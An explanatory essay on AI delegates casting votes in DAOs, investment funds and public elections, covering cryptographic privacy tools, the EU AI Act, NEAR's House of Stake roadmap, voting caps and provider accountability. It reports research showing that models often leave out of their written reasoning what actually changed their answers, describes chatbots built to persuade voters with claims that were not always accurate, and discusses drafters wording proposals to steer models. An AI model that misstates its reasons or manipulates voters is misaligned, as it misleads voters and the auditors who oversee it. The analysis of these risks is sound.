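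A zero-knowledge proof can protect a voter's identity, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a typical design, each eligible voter has a secret number, and the DAO publishes a list of codes made from these numbers. To vote, a member proves that she knows the secret behind one of the codes, without revealing which. She also submits a new code, which the software calculates from her secret and the proposal's number. If she tries to vote again on the same proposal, the software calculates the same code, and the system rejects the second ballot.

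Buterin suggests protecting information with a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. An agent could examine a confidential job application there and release only its judgment. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. An operator could use this to prove that it ran the published instructions, without showing anyone a voter's profile.

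Multi-party computation avoids relying on a single chip by splitting the data among several computers, which calculate a result together without any of them seeing all the data. Buterin would like garbled circuits, a version that relies on cryptography and works for at least two parties, to be used more. These methods are much slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious drawback for a large language model.

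| Tool | What it hides | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Which eligible member cast a ballot | That the voter is eligible and voted only once | Whether she voted freely |
| Secure hardware | The profile and confidential documents | Which model and instructions ran | Whether the chip is secure and the vote matches her views |
| Multi-party computation | Each participant's data from the others | Little without further proofs | Whether the participants secretly pooled their data |

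The protection can be weaker in practice. When votes count in proportion to tokens, someone who casts 1,234,567 votes may be the only holder with that balance, which would identify them. If everyone votes yes, the total reveals every vote. Rodrigues presents zero-knowledge proofs as a guard against bribery, but a member who wants to sell her vote could give the buyer her secret number. Preventing that requires something like the replaceable keys in MACI.

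None of these tools shows whether a steward votes as its user would. They could make bias harder to find, because an auditor who can't link votes to people can't tell whether the errors fall mostly on one group. A private system would therefore need regular fidelity tests with volunteers who agree to reveal their votes.

In a post on ethresear.ch, an Ethereum research forum, BeTrueCore objects to Buterin's plan, arguing that an agent only interprets a person's values, whereas people who vote directly express them. Under its alternative scheme, people would vote privately using zero-knowledge proofs and MACI, and AI could read information but never cast a vote. Interim results would stay hidden until a fixed hour so that voters couldn't be swayed by how others had voted.

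As the objection points out, direct voting removes the risk that a model will miscast someone's vote, but the model could still influence people through its descriptions of proposals. BeTrueCore's scheme also asks participants to make seven decisions a day, taking up to two hours, so it doesn't solve the lack of time that led Buterin to propose stewards. It would weight votes by the "quality of ethical judgments", which would give great power to whoever defined that quality. The scheme hasn't been implemented, and the post draws inspiration from disputed claims that random number generators respond to major world events.

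### When published instructions help manipulators

If the instructions favour proposals with a clear budget and measurable goals, drafters will add both, however meaningless the goals are. Hall imagines a housing measure on a Californian ballot in 2028 whose drafters have tested its wording on the major AI models and included phrases that the models associate with support for housing. Published instructions would make this kind of drafting easier.

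Keeping the instructions secret gives only limited protection. Anyone with access to a service can try different drafts until one works, and Hall reproduced most of ISS's recommendations by working from its general principles. Secret instructions can also leak, giving a former employee or a favoured client an advantage over everyone else. Once the instructions are public, critics can identify phrases that might exploit them and warn the operator.

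There is a much better case for hiding the operator's defences, such as the wordings it uses in tests and the filters it uses to detect hidden text. Voters gain little from seeing these, and an attacker could gain a lot. The operator should disclose them to the auditor instead.

An operator could also delay publishing instructions that are especially easy to exploit. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text before authors submit their proposals, then the full text when voting closes. Anyone could check that the two match, so the operator couldn't alter the text in between without being detected. The auditor would read the text in advance, but voters would see it too late to act on it in that vote, so this method should be an exception.

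### Stated reasons and actual ones

A model can give a convincing reason that had little to do with its decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave AI models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may be more or less reliable, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that an explanation is complete because it is detailed.

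In the Stanford simulation, the software enforced accepted deals, so an agent could have given reasons for voting no while the system recorded a yes. A log of votes should therefore come from the software that records them rather than from the agent's account.

Explanations can also persuade voters to accept a bad vote. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. The chatbots did this mainly by making many factual claims, which weren't always accurate. David Rand, a senior author on the research, pointed out that even accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out. The researchers designed those chatbots to persuade. A delegate only has to explain its vote, but its explanation is still a one-sided argument for that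 vote.

Stated reasons are still worth disclosing if people treat them as claims to check. Suppose a delegate votes against an advertising campaign and says the reason is that the proposal has no budget. An auditor can add a budget and rerun the decision 20 times. If the delegate still votes no 19 times, the missing budget probably wasn't decisive. The delegate might have had another sufficient reason, so the auditor should also vary other features of the proposal.

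The voter can't easily run such tests, but she can notice if the delegate's explanation misstates her views or the proposal. The service should ask for her opinion before showing her the explanation, as in a fidelity test.

### When voters can't act on what they learn

The students in the Stanford simulation couldn't intervene, so even with a perfect log, the student could only have learned why she was losing. Many fund investors would be in a similar position. Disclosure might even help the operator avoid blame by letting it claim that voters knew the rules.

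In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that when governments use AI to summarise public comments, people should be able to trace a summary back to what they contributed and contest it. She also wants governments to connect what they hear to decisions, and warns that consultation that leads to no action produces cynicism rather than trust.

This objection is right about the timing of disclosure. A voter needs to learn of a model change while she can still leave the service or vote for herself, just as she needs to learn the reasons for a vote while she can still act on them.

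But disclosure can work even if some voters can't leave a service. A journalist or a competing service can use a public record to expose a bias, and a regulator can act on it. One person who reads a delegate's instructions carefully can warn thousands of voters who would never read them. Voters who can't leave depend especially on these outsiders.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It exempts systems whose output people aren't directly exposed to, such as software for organising a political campaign.

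A delegate that recommends how a citizen should vote in a referendum is probably covered, even if its operator says it only informs people, because a recommendation is hard to separate from an attempt to influence. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the rule even if many people ask it for voting advice, because coverage under the Act depends on the purpose the provider intended.

The rule applies less clearly to a delegate that casts the ballot itself. Such a system would affect the outcome, but its operator might claim the exemption by arguing that nobody sees the output before the vote. That would be strange, because the most autonomous delegates would then have the fewest duties. A court would probably reject the argument, since the exemption's examples concern campaign administration.

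The Act's rule probably does not cover shareholder and DAO delegates, which are the delegates known to cast binding votes today. According to the preamble, the rule protects the right to vote in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that right concerns public elections.

The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a personal delegate does.

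The provider of a covered system must keep technical documentation, design the system to log its operation and allow human oversight, and meet accuracy standards. It must also register the system in an EU database. These duties overlap with the disclosure schedule, but most of the detailed information goes to regulators and to organisations that use the system. The high-risk rules don't require a public voting record or a list of funders.

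The duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Until then, an organisation considering a delegate for public votes will have to write the disclosures it needs into its contract with the operator.

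## Deciding how much authority to give and how to take it back

An AI delegate's authority can grow in five steps: summarising proposals, recommending a vote, voting unless the voter objects in time, voting on its own, and bargaining with other agents over votes. At each step the delegate takes over something the voter used to do, so before allowing it, an organisation should ask for evidence that the voter can safely stop doing it.

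| Level | What the voter still does | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Decides from the summary | Two random groups, one given summaries and the other full proposals, vote in similar proportions |
| Recommend | Decides after seeing the advice | The delegate predicts her votes better with her profile than without it, and its errors don't lean one way |
| Vote unless she objects | Reads notices and stops bad votes | Volunteers stop most of the wrong votes planted in a trial |
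| Vote alone | Reviews the record and corrects her profile | Votes stay faithful after rewording and months of use, and withdrawal works |
| Bargain | Limits what the delegate may trade | Voters approve of the deals it makes in many simulated runs |

The third level can seem safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator sends each volunteer notices of 20 trial votes, five of which contradict the volunteer's stated preferences. If a typical volunteer stops only one of the five, the delegate is in practice voting alone, and the evaluator should judge it by the standard for delegates that vote alone.

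### The case for stopping at advice

When an AI delegate advises voters instead of voting for them, its mistakes affect the count only if voters follow its advice. If a model would wrongly switch 6% of its users' votes by voting for them, but only half of those users would follow its advice, then as an adviser it would wrongly switch 3%. A voter who disagrees with a recommendation also learns that the delegate has misread her.

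Personal agents could do much of what Andrew Hall wants from them without any voting power. His examples in *Building Political Superintelligence* include watching school board and city council meetings, flagging decisions that affect the user and filing public comments. In an interview with Gilson, he argued that a small and fairly extreme minority can capture local politics because most people are too busy to pay attention. An agent that told a parent which meeting mattered would help with this problem and still leave her to decide what to say.

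But a recommendation with an "accept all" button is close to autonomous voting, so an evaluator should count how many recommendations users accept within a few seconds. Advice also doesn't help people who ignore it. Hall considers human approval essential for some decisions, such as deploying a powerful new model, but argues that requiring it for every decision would lose the speed and scale that make AI useful in governance.

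That loss seems worth accepting in public elections. But requiring a small investor's approval mostly leaves the decision with the fund's manager, so a well-tested delegate that votes without it could give her more influence.

### NEAR's plan for AI delegates

The blockchain network NEAR has published one of the most detailed plans for increasing delegates' authority. Its governance body, House of Stake, opened in August 2025. Members get votes by locking up NEAR tokens, and get more votes for locking them up longer. In its launch post, House of Stake described a final phase of "swarm governance", in which AI agents representing thousands of members would work together.

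NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* makes agents' autonomy depend on the system getting better information about what members want and on agents following those wishes more faithfully. This is a sensible principle, but the draft sets no thresholds for deciding when to increase autonomy.

Under the draft, AI would first explain and screen proposals. Developers would then group members by opinion and build an "archetype", or basic persona, for each main group. Later, a member could turn the nearest archetype into a "digital twin" by adding private information about herself. Archetypes would be cheap to build, but they could exaggerate majorities. If 600 of the 1,000 members behind an archetype favoured a proposal, the archetype might cast all 1,000 votes in favour.

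The draft also lets members describe, in ordinary language, how much authority an agent has on different issues. A member might let her agent vote alone on small grants but not on the supply of tokens. But if the agent's own model classifies each proposal, it also determines how much authority the agent has. A fixed rule, such as a spending limit, would be safer.

NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* scheduled three products: a dashboard for the end of 2025, a delegate agent for early 2026 and a "manager agent" for the second quarter of 2026. Its author, Jack Laing, had reduced the plan to these three after readers complained that the draft tried to do too much. The delegate would vote according to the dashboard's evaluations of proposals. These would initially check that a proposal was clear, complete, in the right format and consistent with NEAR's mission, values and current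 priorities. Members could make personal versions later.

The first delegate would therefore vote by the Foundation team's criteria, whatever an individual member wanted. Members' interests can conflict, as they do over a proposal called HSP-029. According to The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance ceiling to 1.6%* (2026), it lowers the annual limit on new tokens from 2.5% to 1.6% over two years. For people who earn new tokens by staking (committing tokens to help run the network), the projected yield would fall from about 5.3% to 3.4%. Holders of the roughly 57% of tokens that aren't staked would benefit because their share of the total would shrink more slowly. A clear, complete proposal that fits NEAR's mission can still help one member and hurt another, so the delegate would need a personal profile to determine which of them it represents.

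Under Laing's plan, the manager agent would add and remove group members, deciding who makes decisions rather than making them itself. Choosing a committee can matter more than any single vote, so an organisation should require even stronger evidence before granting an agent that power.

#### What NEAR had built by late 2026

Laing and a colleague released an early version of the dashboard in late 2025, which summarised proposals, screened them and answered questions. Laing and Waugh's *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)* (2025) also promised a preview of the delegate by the end of the year, but the team later stopped adding features so that it could improve the existing ones. One tester found that a general chat page answered a question about Ukrainian history but gave only generic advice on how to create a proposal. The assistant on the proposal pages correctly refused to answer the unrelated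 history question.

Around the same time, House of Stake said it was developing "verifiable AI delegates" and would start joint research with Stanford OpenLab in January 2026. One research question was whether AI-assisted delegation could reduce voter fatigue. House of Stake's members would evaluate any resulting prototypes.

AI delegates then disappeared from the published priorities. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* for 2026 lists work on delegates' experience and on carrying out decisions, but no AI delegate. House of Stake's published plan for April to December 2026 doesn't mention one either. Blockworks' *NEAR Protocol Token Transparency Filing*, with details checked in September 2026, describes governance as voting by tokenholders, who also passed HSP-029 in early November.

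No AI delegate is known to have voted in House of Stake, so NEAR appears to have stayed at the first of the five levels. The delay doesn't show that its delegate failed. Laing expected AI delegates to take years to gain most of the voting power, "if ever".

Gathering evidence at House of Stake would also be slow. If its proposals are numbered consecutively, it reached number 29 about 15 months after opening. At that pace, 300 votes would take about 13 years, and even if none of them were a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1%. An evaluator would have to add trial votes and proposals from other DAOs.

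### Whether voters use the controls they have

Large asset managers began letting some fund investors choose a voting policy as early as 2021. Fulay and colleagues report that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street offer a menu of policies, which proxy advisers design and administer. Take-up in Vanguard's pilot was 2%, according to a 2025 figure. Investors who didn't use the menu may have been satisfied with the manager, uninterested in voting, unaware of the offer or unhappy with every policy on it. A personal delegate would help only with the last of these problems.

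People who have taken some trouble to get a vote often don't delegate it. By 23 March 2026, 425 addresses had locked tokens to vote in House of Stake, and only 139 (33%) had delegated to someone else. House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence. Addresses aren't a precise count of members, but the figures suggest that many active members would prefer an adviser to a delegate that votes for them.

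The right to object corrects few errors when few investors use it. Suppose a service votes for a million investors and gets 10% of the votes wrong. If 2% of the investors read their notices and stop every wrong vote planned for them, they correct 2,000 of the 100,000 errors. The share of correct votes rises only from 90% to 90.2%.

The same 20,000 readers could still protect the others if the service pooled their objections. They would normally object to about 2,000 votes. If they objected to 5,000 on one proposal, the service could hold back everyone's votes while a person investigated. An organised group might object just to cause a delay, so the service should never reverse the votes automatically.

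More people might read notices if they received fewer of them. Fulay and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could explain unexpected votes and point out proposals close to an investor's main values. They want long pilots with asset managers to test whether this makes investors more involved or encourages them to stop paying attention.

Automatic enrolment would solve low take-up, but it would give a service the votes of many people who had never examined it. Automatically enrolling people to receive summaries seems reasonable because nobody loses a vote. A delegate that votes on its own should need each person's consent first, even if most people never reply to the request.

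### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | Providers | Every model needs testing, and similar models may share errors |
| Portable profiles | Operators that would keep voters by keeping their data | Services need a common format, and private views can leak in transit |
| Self-hosted models | Providers and hosts | Voters need hardware and skill, and must handle their own security |
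| Caps on one operator's votes | Popular operators | Some voters can't use the delegate they prefer |
| Review periods | Delegates and anyone who has steered them | Decisions take longer, and reviewers gain power |
| Expiry of mandates | Operators with inattentive voters | People who forget to renew lose their representation |
| Abstention when unsure | Providers whose models' defaults would fill gaps in profiles | Turnout falls, and outsiders can try to cause abstentions |

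A choice of operators and portable profiles work best together. However many competitors an operator has, a voter can't easily leave it if it holds the only copy of her profile. NEAR's plan includes portable private memory and delegates that anyone can copy and adapt, which would let members change a delegate's criteria without starting again.

Self-hosting gives a technically skilled voter the most control over when her model changes, but most people won't do it. Blockworks describes a partial alternative from NEAR AI, the network's AI business, which runs open models in secure hardware that signs a record of the model used for each request. This makes it harder for a host to secretly substitute another model, but the user still depends on the host to keep the service running.

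#### How large a cap should be

A cap on an AI delegate's voting power limits the damage from a bad update or a manipulative proposal, even if nobody detects the problem. One member of NEAR's forum asked for a limit on the votes given to NEAR's planned agent because it was too early to trust the agent with much voting power.

The size of the cap should depend on how easily a service's votes move together. Suppose one change of wording could switch a net share *f* of a service's users, and the organisation wants to protect any result with more than a margin *m* above or below half the votes. The service's share of the votes cast should then be at most

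*c* = *m*/*f*

If a wording can switch 10% of users and the organisation wants to protect margins above two percentage points, the cap is 20%. A service that casts all its votes as one block can switch 100% of them, so its cap would be 2%. A single cap for both kinds of service would be too strict for personal delegates or too loose for a block.

A gentler method than turning voters away is to let each voter name several acceptable delegates. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* proposes that software then choose among them to keep the largest number of votes held by any one delegate as low as possible. In its mathematical model, allowing two choices instead of one greatly reduces that number. The AI delegates a voter names should run on different providers' models, or the votes might move to another operator but still depend on the same provider.

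An operator could evade a cap by splitting into five services. Fulay and colleagues point to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal by Alan Chan and others for shared technical systems similar to internet protocols. These include ways to link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. With such links, a DAO could apply one cap to all five services, but it would need to protect voters' privacy when identifying their agents.

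#### Time limits and abstentions

Review periods give people time to catch a bad vote before it takes effect. After the vote on HSP-029, House of Stake's Security Council still had to review it. A 90-day grace period follows, and the change becomes binding only after the computers that run the network adopt an upgrade. An error here would be easier to stop than one in a vote that releases money immediately, so a delegate could reasonably have more authority over slow decisions than over instant payments.

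This protection slows decisions. House of Stake found that a proposal could take more than 30 days from submission to execution, and planned to test a faster process alongside the existing one from May to November 2026. The Security Council also has a final veto, so the review restrains delegates by giving power to a small group.

Mandates that expire would help with inactive delegates. In House of Stake, some human delegates gained substantial voting power while abstaining or hardly voting. Under a one-year limit, their supporters would have had to choose again. A renewal notice could show a voter three of her delegate's recent votes and ask whether she agreed with them. If she doesn't answer, her vote should go unused, because passing it to the operator or the board would reward them for her silence.

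Abstention is harder to judge. If a delegate is 60% sure that its voter would support a proposal, a yes vote adds an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 votes to the side she favours, while abstaining adds nothing. By this reasoning, a delegate should vote whenever it is more than 50% sure which side its voter favours.

But that works only if its confidence is accurate and based on information about her. A model could have 60% confidence because of its own default values, and if thousands of delegates made the same mistake, their errors wouldn't cancel out. The better rule is to abstain when her profile contains nothing relevant, however confident the model is, or to ask her, as Buterin's proposed stewards would.

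### Taking the votes back

Members who dismiss a delegate may not be able to stop its next vote. Draft procedures for House of Stake fix each delegate's voting power when the Screening Committee, a group that reviews proposals, approves a proposal for voting. This helps stop people from using the same tokens twice. But if a member sees her delegate's reasons on the second day of voting and withdraws her delegation, she may change only later votes.

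A better system would let a voter replace her delegate's ballot with her own on the same proposal until the deadline. The software would subtract her tokens from the delegate's total before adding her direct vote. A service could test this by asking volunteers to overrule their delegates in a trial vote and counting how many succeed in time without help. The service should also let her delete her profile or restore an earlier version, since a delegate that keeps using a damaged profile will repeat its mistakes.

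Members also need a way to stop many delegates at once. NEAR Foundation's draft proposes a veto that only humans can use, as a check on agents that deliberate and decide together. Without this veto, the same agents that caused a problem could vote to keep it. But House of Stake counts tokens partly because it considers this the most effective way to stop one person from posing as many voters. A human-only veto would need a reliable way to recognise people, which a count of tokens can't provide.

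### Binding the provider

Most of these safeguards leave the provider free to change its model, and asking the provider to behave well doesn't solve the ownership problem. Hall proposes that agents should owe their users something close to a fiduciary's duty of loyalty, backed by a technical design that makes violations detectable.

Loyalty would have to mean applying each user's instructions without favouring the provider or another customer, because users want opposite results and a provider can't help them all win. This would be hard for a provider with many kinds of business. A lawyer generally can't represent both sides in a dispute, but the same provider might run delegates for a company's shareholders and supply the software that the company's managers use to draft proposals.

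Suppose a provider changed its model to favour a large customer. If it hid the change, signed records from secure hardware could show that it was not running the model it had promised. If it announced the new version as a routine update, the records would match the announced version, and only tests of the model's votes could reveal the bias. Enforcing the duty would require both kinds of evidence.

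Fulay and colleagues warn that fiduciary responsibility for AI voting is legally uncertain. Compensation would also be difficult, because one small investor's vote has almost no financial value and the result might stand even after a court found a breach. Fixed penalties, or a regulator that could act for all users, would probably deter a provider more than individual claims would. Heavy liability might also drive small providers out of the market, leaving fewer models to choose from.

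AI companies have published their own rules for models, including Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles. Hall calls these rules serious intellectual work but regards them as memos from enlightened leaders, because the companies can rewrite them and no outside body enforces them.

The companies' documents do address some of the dangers. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells its Claude models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that a model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution also says that it is likely to change as the company learns more. A company has good reason to keep such rules open to revision, since a mistake in a permanent rule could affect millions of users.

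Hall's criticism still holds because these rules constrain the model more than the company that trains it. An instruction to refuse Anthropic's improper requests offers little protection if Anthropic can train a new model without it. Publishing the rules still has some value, because outsiders can test the model against them, and a company that misled customers about following them could face legal action or lose business.

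Hall thinks companies will give up real power only if government, competition or public demand pushes them to, and he considers each of these too weak alone. He proposes conditional commitments like those in arms control, in which a company agrees to give an outside reviewer the authority to halt its work if its competitors agree to do so too. No individual voter could negotiate such a commitment, but a large fund or DAO could at least require its provider by contract to give notice of model changes, allow an auditor access and let it leave with its members' profiles.
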